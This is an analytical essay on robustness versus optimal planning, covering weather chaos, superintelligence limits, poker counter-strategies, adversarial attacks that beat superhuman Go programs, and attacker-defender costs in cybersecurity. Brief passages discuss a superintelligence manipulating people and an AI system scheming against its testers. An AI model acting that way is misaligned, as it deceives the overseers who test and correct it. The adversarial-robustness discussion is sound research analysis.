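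Weather may be even harder to predict. In pinball, an error grows at the same rate whatever its size, but in the atmosphere, errors in small swirls grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes one day for its last doubling before it ruins a forecast, half a day for the doubling before that, a quarter of a day for the one before, and so on. Then it will ruin the forecast within two days, however small it starts, so better measurements eventually add almost nothing. This is the strict meaning of the *butterfly effect*, and meteorologists have long used it to argue that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

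### How far AI has moved weather forecasts

Some limits that experts thought were fundamental applied only to their methods. One older estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records alone, without physics, would require about 10³⁰ years of data. But *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns in how weather changes, and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

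Hurricane forecasts improved in the same way. Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* describes a specialist who had written that predictions of storm paths might have reached their limits, but who called the performance of the company's new model potentially revolutionary after seeing it. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google DeepMind's model has beaten the center's official forecasts two seasons in a row.

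Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates to about a decade of ordinary progress. For example, Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

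Better forecasts of this kind make robust plans less wasteful. Suppose the error in the predicted landfall grows by 50 km a day and a city needs three days to evacuate. With the earlier models, officials had to evacuate everyone within 150 km on either side of the predicted point. If three-day forecasts become as good as two-day ones, they can reduce that distance to 100 km, and a third fewer people leave home. But they still have to evacuate 200 km of coast, even though the worst winds will hit only part of it.

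Hurricane forecasters blend several models and check them against aircraft and satellite data instead of relying only on the most accurate model. They do this because individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections" from one run to the next, as Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The blend may be a little less accurate on days when the best model is right, but it protects the public when that model's forecast changes suddenly.

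Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that AI models also have trouble with extremes unlike anything in their training records. A forecaster can therefore be better on average and still be unreliable in the rare cases that matter most to a robust plan.

### Looking a month ahead with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) tests whether the two-week limit is real, using GraphCast, another AI model from Google DeepMind. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and ran the forecast again. After many rounds, the error at ten days had fallen by 86% on average, and all 732 forecasts had improved. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in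 weather data. In a smaller set of forecasts, tuned against 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires data on the weather it is meant to predict. When Vonich and Hakim applied only the average adjustment, which is the same for every day, the error fell by just 1% to 2%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from corrections specific to each day, which so far can be calculated only after the weather has occurred.

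Some of the adjustments also seem to compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting values to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. That comparison may understate the improvement in the starting data, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of it.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists thought. But AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models struggle to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

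Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 neural networks of identical design on a simple simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on the full data did reproduce it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

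Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, and the version that forecasts in one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also reuses its own output 24 times as often, which could add errors of another kind, so the simple system gives cleaner evidence.

A less faithful model can therefore forecast better, because it learns the average effect of small motions without tracking their errors. This helps explain why AI forecasts are good, but it also makes it doubtful that AI models show how predictable the real atmosphere is. The two-week limit now looks less certain, but no one knows how to make detailed forecasts a month ahead.

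### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

The pinball calculation is part of a wider argument about *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. A planner has to predict the results of its actions. If no intelligence can predict some of the results that matter, there is a limit to how well any planner can do, and extra intelligence helps little near that limit. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's analysis, adds that a planner may still be able to predict other things about a chaotic system, such as its statistics. A farmer cannot know whether it will rain on a particular day next June, but can know that June is usually dry.

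The argument could also apply to people. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies small differences in the same way. If it does, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly how someone would respond to a long campaign of persuasion, which would make manipulation harder.

One reply is that the same reasoning would rule out things humans have already done, such as landing on the Moon, since humans also live among chaotic systems. Chaos would limit a superintelligence to roughly human achievements only if people had already found most of the regularities worth exploiting, or if every route to its goals depended on something unpredictable. Nobody has shown either, and recent progress in weather forecasting is some evidence against the first.

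Another reply is that steering a system takes less foresight than predicting it. To predict 100 bounces of a pinball from the start, a planner would need to know the ball's initial position to within about 10⁻⁷⁰ of a bumper's width. But if a player can nudge the ball to within 0.1 mm of the intended path after every bounce, the error grows only to 0.5 mm before the next correction. The player can continue this way indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapidly vibrating its pivot can hold it upright without any prediction of its motion.

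To steer the ball, the player needs accurate measurements, quick corrections and constant access to it. If any of these fails, the player can predict only a few bounces ahead. For example, if the player can correct the ball only after every fourth bounce, an error of 0.1 mm grows to 6 cm between corrections, and the ball misses the bumper. Other people may also work against the player, and a less intelligent defender who corrects more often can cancel the effect of an occasional clever nudge.

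The website If Anyone Builds It, which warns about superintelligence, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. In the same way, a superintelligence might reliably reach a goal by a route nobody could foresee. The example is sound for chess, where Stockfish sees the whole board and can respond to every move, but a planner in the world often sees only part of the situation and may get just one attempt.

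Heninger and the critics agree on more than their argument suggests. Heninger notes that expert pinball players avoid the chaotic bumpers. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. The critics say a superintelligence should likewise choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. The two sides mainly disagree about how many valuable goals lie in parts of the world that a planner cannot predict, steer or avoid.

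Avoiding chaos is also a form of robustness. A pinball player who stays on the ramps gives up the points the bumpers would have scored. A player with perfect foresight could collect those points too, but no real player could, however intelligent. The loss is therefore smaller when measured against the best achievable play than against perfect foresight, just as the robust antenna gave up only performance that no manufacturer could reach.

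### Best performance and consistent performance

A planner can also fail at something well within its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

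The gap between a model's best score and its consistent score ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable. Better models were more consistent, but none was fully so. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models sometimes got wrong, so it probably overstates how often the models fail at ordinary tasks.

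Even rare errors add up in a long plan. If each of 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time and the plan needs them all, it succeeds only 54% of the time. If the planner checks every step and can repeat a failed one once, each step succeeds 99.91% of the time and the whole plan 98%, while the planner repeats only 0.6 steps on average. When checking is easy, this robustness takes little extra work, and a more reliable planner needs even less because it has fewer steps to repeat.

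The second attempt helps only if the planner notices that the first failed and does not repeat the mistake. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A system that misreads a dial may misread it again when it checks, which is a common-cause failure. The chance of success then stays close to 54%, and can fall much lower if an opponent discovers which dials the system misreads.

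## Against an opponent who adapts, does it pay to exploit or to play safe?

An opponent who knows which mistakes a planner makes can provoke them. Exploiting an opponent's habit is also risky, because the opponent may change it. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in poker, Go and chess, where they can replay the same contest thousands of times and count the wins.

### Paper against rock

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Always choosing paper is the *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against one particular way of playing. It is optimal under a nominal model in which the opponent never changes. Once the opponent notices and switches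 to always playing scissors, the player loses every round.

A player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability averages zero against anyone. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy is also Wald's maximin choice, since no other strategy has a better guaranteed average. The even mix has an exploitability of 0, compared with 1 for always playing paper, but on average it wins nothing from an opponent who plays too much rock.

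| Strategy | Gain per round if the opponent keeps the habit | Result per round against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the middle row keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, which does worst against an opponent who plays a lot of rock, but it still plays some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

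If the opponent takes 20 rounds to notice the exploitation, and the player then takes 5 rounds to notice the opponent's change, always playing paper gains 5 points and then loses all 5. The middle strategy gains 3.3 points and then loses at most 1.7. Always playing paper comes out ahead only if the opponent takes more than four times as long to notice as the player does, while the middle strategy comes out ahead if the opponent takes more than twice as long.

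### Modelled opponents in poker

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measures the same tradeoff in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It reports winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

To model an opponent, the researchers recorded about 5 million hands of its play and counted what it did in each situation. They then computed the best response to this model in a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands as identical. They did this for seven poker programs and played each response against all seven and against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

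They also computed a *restricted Nash response*, which is an equilibrium strategy for an altered game where the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can play freely the rest of the time. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model. For the tournament, they chose p so that the exploitability was about 100 millibets.

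The table gives results for four of the seven modelled programs. "Rest" is the average against the other seven of the eight programs.

| Program modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: rest | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: rest | Equilibrium: against it | Equilibrium: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
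| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 | 54 |

The best response to A60, a very weak program, won 2,170 millibets a hand from it but lost to every other program. Against five of the seven programs, the restricted responses won at least 62% as much as the best responses did. Against the two weakest, A60 and A80, they won only a little over a quarter as much, but that was at least six times what the equilibrium program won.

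In all seven cases, the restricted response earned less than the equilibrium program against the rest, by 2 to 47 millibets. Whether to use it therefore depends on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose that if the model is wrong, the opponent is equally likely to be any of the other seven. The restricted response then earns more on average than the equilibrium strategy if the model's chance of being right exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 5% to 31% depending on the program. For the best response, the threshold ranges from 20% to 80%.

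When Johanson and colleagues varied p, the player's winnings against the modelled program rose steeply at first as the player became more exploitable, then flattened. A player who backs off slightly from the best response therefore wins only a little less but becomes much harder to exploit.

A small error in the opponent model can also reduce winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differ only in how long the same algorithm ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75 millibets, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 won 111.

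Johanson and colleagues then built two adaptive players that chose among four counter-strategies during a match according to which was winning. One used best responses and the other restricted responses. Against two programs from other teams that neither player had modelled, the player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium program, while the one with best responses did poorly. Limited exploitation therefore worked even against unfamiliar opponents. However, none of the opposing programs had been designed to detect exploitation, so the tournament did not test the calculated worst case for each strategy.

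### Superhuman Go programs that lost to bad play

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this held in practice by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal settings.

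The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues prevented this with a simple rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned the *cyclic attack*, in which it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

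Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock, paper, scissors. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture, so its estimates gave it no reason to play more cautiously.

A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with.

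### Defences and fresh attackers

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which mostly combines information from neighboring points, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

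Each defence faced attackers trained against it. The table includes one result from a summary of the same work, *Beyond the Board*, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
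| Cyclic practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gave up two stones for no reason and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table used rings of stones, which to a human differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had practised on but not new variants.

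Every defence raised the amount of computing an attacker needed, and the separate attacker in the table hardly ever won once the defender examined 4,096 positions. But the defences worked much better against a fixed attack than against an attacker who could keep training. In robust optimisation terms, the known attacks were the uncertainty set, and the attackers looked for new attacks just outside it.

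In the nine-round procedure, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is at fault, because a program that only meets opponents that choose moves the way it does may never explore such positions. They propose finding attacks with less computing, training against a varied population of opponents, and letting defenders keep learning while attackers do.

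### Has anyone closed the gap?

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates ordinary layers with transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the cyclic attack had a 24% probability of success against this network, compared with 70% against an ordinary one. The mixed network also played better in general, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary network.

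This is a large improvement against recorded attacks, but KataGo's earlier defences also did well against attacks they were trained on. The test did not include an attacker trained against the new network. Tseng and colleagues broke all three defences they tested by training attackers against them.

KataGo adopted transformers in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new networks as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers, so it is unknown whether they are still vulnerable to such attacks.

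### Playing from behind and from ahead

Some chess engines start games against humans with one or more of the engine's pieces missing. If the engine assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply, nearly every move looks hopeless, and the engine may trade pieces and lose slowly.

Suppose the engine can make a quiet trade or set a trap that has one clear refutation. Against an equally strong opponent, it would win 5% of games after the trade and 1% after the trap. A human opponent misses the refutation 40% of the time, so the trap wins 40% of games, while the trade wins perhaps 15%. The trap is therefore the better choice against the human, even though it is the weaker move by the engine's usual standard.

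The developers of Leela Chess Zero first approached this with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine judge positions as if it were much stronger than its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a value of 450 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 93%. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who was unsure of some details, the engine without Contempt played worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions. The deeper search found the refutations of its most promising traps, and the engine then avoided those traps because it wrongly treated the opponent as able to find the refutations too.

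The developers then trained networks specifically for handicap games. In the training games, Leela with Contempt played against an engine that imitates strong human players, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). A participant's account, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, describes the resulting networks as much stronger than Contempt alone. One network does not suit every handicap, because Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts the difference between giving up a queen and giving up a queen for a knight at more than 400 rating points.

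These strategies still depend on human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a bot that plays without either knight and does almost as well against humans as one that gives up a queen for a knight. The International Master Kacper Drozdowski beat it convincingly in test games with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. The organisers then decided to hold the challenge only without the extra second.

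Leela gives up very little safety by playing for traps. Because it starts without a knight, even its safest strategy should lose to a perfect opponent, so its traps can hardly make the result worse. A player who starts ahead could lose that advantage by playing for traps.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. After losing the first game badly, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the game with that opening by 4.5 points.

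In the deciding game, Shin mostly avoided fights and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). An attack he began at move 80 gave him enough territory to secure the win early, and he then played the endgame carefully, repeatedly checking the count. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game, and three games are too few to measure either side's strength. But the match illustrates how a player with a margin can choose an adequate, robust plan, while a player who is behind has to take risks.

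### What games leave out

Board and card games have fixed rules, so both sides know every legal move and agree on what counts as winning. An equilibrium strategy protects only against moves included in the game, but a real opponent can do something that nobody listed, as Van Riper did with motorcycle couriers in the 2002 war game. The protection also depends on there being two sides with opposite interests. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose if two of the others cooperate.

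Games also allow more practice against the same opponent than an army or a burglar usually gets against the actual target. Johanson and colleagues needed millions of hands to model one opponent, and they estimated that a player who is 10 millibets a hand stronger needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses.

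Attackers can get such practice if the target uses software they can copy, or software with similar flaws. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. Humans who had learned its strategy did much better and beat several other leading programs.

Losing a game also does little lasting harm. A poker program that loses a hand plays the next one, but an attacker who fails in the real world may not get another chance. A contributor to the discussion of Leela's handicap games argues that this matters for contests between AI systems and their testers. The testers can learn from a failed strategy and try another, while an AI system whose scheme fails may end up in a much worse position and may not remember the failure well enough to learn from it.

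## Who pays more for robustness, the attacker or the defender?

Preparing for surprise can take one side much more effort than the other when the two start from different positions, as a burglar and a homeowner do. The burglar chooses the night and the window, while the homeowner has to lock every window every night. The homeowner, however, knows the house and can call the police.

Many strategists assume that robustness is a greater burden for defenders, because they have to cover every approach. Others argue that it is greater for attackers, because one surprise can break the chain of steps in an attack. This section uses simple numbers to illustrate how heavy each burden can be, and records of cyberattacks to show which tends to be heavier in practice.

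### Ten targets and one budget

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses a defender who divides limited resources among several sites while a strategic adversary, such as a terrorist group, looks for the best one to strike. In the simplest case, protecting one site does not protect the others.

Suppose the defender has 100 units to spread over ten equally valuable targets, and the attacker sees the allocation before choosing a target. Each unit at a target lowers the chance of a successful attack there by one percentage point, as in the classroom exercise *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019). Under the defender's nominal model, the attacker will strike target 1.

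| Units on target 1 | Units on each other target | Success of an attack on target 1 | Success of an attack on the weakest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 55 | 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The even split is the maximin choice, because any other division leaves some target with fewer than 10 units. But it gives up 90 points of protection against the expected attack to gain 10 points against an attacker who chooses freely. Cutting the attacker's chance of success to 50% takes 50 units if the defender knows the target and 500 if it doesn't. The attacker can adapt without extra resources by moving to whichever target has the least protection.

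Powell also considers spending on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorism, which can protect every site at once. Suppose 50 of the 100 units pay for intelligence work that stops 40% of attacks, whatever their target, and the defender splits the other 50 evenly. An attack then succeeds 57% of the time (0.6 × 95%) instead of 90%. Much of the defender's disadvantage therefore comes from having to protect sites one by one.

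It also helps to know what the attacker wants. In one version of the classroom exercise, the defender values four targets equally, but the attacker earns 4, 8, 12 or 16 points for hitting them. If the defender puts 25 units on each, the attacker chooses the 16-point target and succeeds 75% of the time. The defender could instead put about 54 units on that target, 38 on the 12-point target, 8 on the 8-point target and none on the 4-point target. The attacker can then expect about 7.4 points from any of the three guarded targets and 4 from the unguarded one. By moving a fraction of a unit, the defender can make the 16-point target slightly the most attractive, and attacks there succeed 46% of the time. However, this plan is brittle, because an attacker that prefers the unguarded target will always succeed.

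In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell describes the dilemma of a defender who knows that one site is especially weak. Spending more to protect the site makes it harder to hit, but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker.

### A chain of ten steps

The attacker in the allocation model sees everything and makes one move, so nothing can surprise it. Real attackers seldom have these advantages. A team that wants to sabotage a factory has to gather information, bring in people and equipment, enter, find the right machine, damage it and often escape. Each step depends on the earlier ones, and the team has to hide what it is doing from guards who know the building better.

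If an attacker's plan needs ten independent steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the attacker prepares an equally reliable, independent fallback for every step, a step fails only when both options fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The whole plan then works 97.5% of the time.

Fallbacks are rarely that independent. An informer may know about both routes into the factory, or a new guard schedule may close both. Suppose such common-cause failures account for 2 percentage points of the 5% chance of failure at each step.

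| Options at each step | All failures independent | With 2% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Main route only | 60% | 60% |
| One fallback | 97.5% | 81% |
| Two fallbacks | 99.9% | 82% |

With common-cause failure, the plan's chance of success cannot exceed 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%, however many fallbacks the attackers add. To raise that limit, they would have to find and remove the shared causes, and they may not know what those are.

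Fallbacks are riskier when a plan must stay secret. An airline can keep a spare aircraft in plain view, but each fallback in a secret plan may require another visit, purchase or accomplice. If preparing each fallback has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the success rate with ten fallbacks falls from 97.5% to 88%. At an exposure risk of about 4.8% each, the fallbacks no longer improve the success rate. With the common-cause failures included, the break-even risk is about 3%.

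A long chain also gives the defender more chances to interrupt it. If guards have an independent 10% chance of noticing each of the ten steps, they have a 65% chance of noticing at least one. A network intrusion may involve far more actions. If it takes 1,000 and the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 63%. To bring this down to about 10%, the intruder has to make each action ten times harder to notice. This helps explain why CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), a study for the US Navy, found that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders.

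Noticing an intruder is useful only if someone responds. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported on exercises in which its staff broke into two organisations (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). A water facility quickly isolated them and stopped them from going further, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

### Counting costs instead of break-ins

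Cyber conflict is a useful test because both sides carry a burden. Defenders have to protect many machines, while attackers often work in secret on networks they did not build. Scholars appear to lean toward the view that cyberspace favors the attacker, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), but have not reached a consensus.

Frequent break-ins do not show that attack costs less than defence. Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that analysts should compare the value of an operation with its cost to both sides. Suppose a thief spends $20,000 on an attack that steals $100,000, and the victim could have prevented it for $5,000. The attack was profitable, but the defence the victim failed to buy was the better bargain.

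Slayton applied this approach to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their relatively simple goals and to poor management by defenders. The advantage declines as operations become more complex.

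This fits the arithmetic of the ten-step plan. A saboteur's plan has more steps and fewer acceptable outcomes than a data thief's, because the saboteur has to know how one particular machine and its safety systems behave, while the thief can often take whatever the network holds. But Stuxnet is a single case, and its cost estimate is rough because the states usually blamed for it have never published its budget.

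### Speed, intensity and control

Robustness also takes attackers more time and limits the scale of what they can achieve. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations face a tradeoff among speed (how quickly they produce their effect), intensity (how much harm they do) and control (how far the attackers can determine what happens). Increasing one tends to reduce the other two.

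Maschmeyer argues that attackers face tradeoffs because they depend on secretly exploiting systems that belong to someone else. Hurrying leaves them less time to learn how a system works, and aiming for a large effect makes them more likely to give themselves away or cause unintended damage.

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The attack was fairly well controlled, but it was slow and limited, and the lights came back within hours. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 was intense but badly controlled. It destroyed data across Ukraine and also spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

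Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that this judgment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trilemma applies to any operation that relies on secret exploitation.

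The trilemma is a tendency, not a theorem like Bode's integral, so a more skilled attacker could improve on all three measures at once. An attacker with a large margin might get enough of all three for its purpose. But most attackers have limited time and skill, so they can get a predictable result only if they accept a slow or small one.

### Why many attackers reuse old tools

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) propose in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers put off building a new attack tool while the old one is still profitable, because turning a software flaw into a working tool has a large fixed cost. Security planners often assume instead, as in the allocation model, that attackers may exploit every weakness they can find.

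Suppose a criminal group earns $10,000 a month with an old tool and would earn $15,000 with a new one that costs $100,000 to develop. The new tool would take 20 months to pay for itself, so the group has little reason to hurry. The old tool fails against anyone who has updated their software, but that doesn't matter to the group as long as enough people haven't updated.

Allodi and colleagues model attackers who target many victims, and predict that they will prefer to exploit only one flaw per software version. They tested the model on two million attack signatures. In an earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci analysed attacks on more than a million real systems. They found that the great majority of attacks on each software version used a single flaw, and that attackers kept a tool for two years before replacing it.

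These attackers give up almost nothing to be robust. They use an adequate tool against many targets, so they need no fallback when one victim turns out to be secure. Their habits also help the defender, because if most attacks use one flaw, a company can avoid most of the danger by fixing that flaw first.

That benefit may not last if AI makes new tools cheap to build. If the development cost in the example fell to $10,000, the new tool would pay for itself in two months. So far attackers have mainly used AI to do familiar things faster. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This evidence covers only a few months and mostly concerns organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

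### When both sides invest more

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the effect depends on how much they already invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both cases, growing investment favored the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

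In a simplified model of how this can happen, a program has 20 flaws. Each side finds each flaw with the same probability, independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
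| 99.9% | 2% |

When the attacker and defender each search a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. But once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker finds. Something similar may happen on a battlefield, where a small army leaves gaps in its front that a large one can close.

Software makers now seem to be searching much harder for vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a single month. Nobody knows how many remain, so we can't tell which row of the table describes today's software.

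A patch also protects only those who install it. Suppose both sides find 99% of the flaws but a company installs only four in five of the patches. The attacker's chance of having a usable flaw is then 99%, not 18%. Such a company gets none of the benefit shown in the last rows, however good the search becomes. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). One plausible reason is that a hospital has to worry about an automated defence shutting down the wrong system, while a criminal cares little what an attack breaks.

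### An AI attacker with nobody watching

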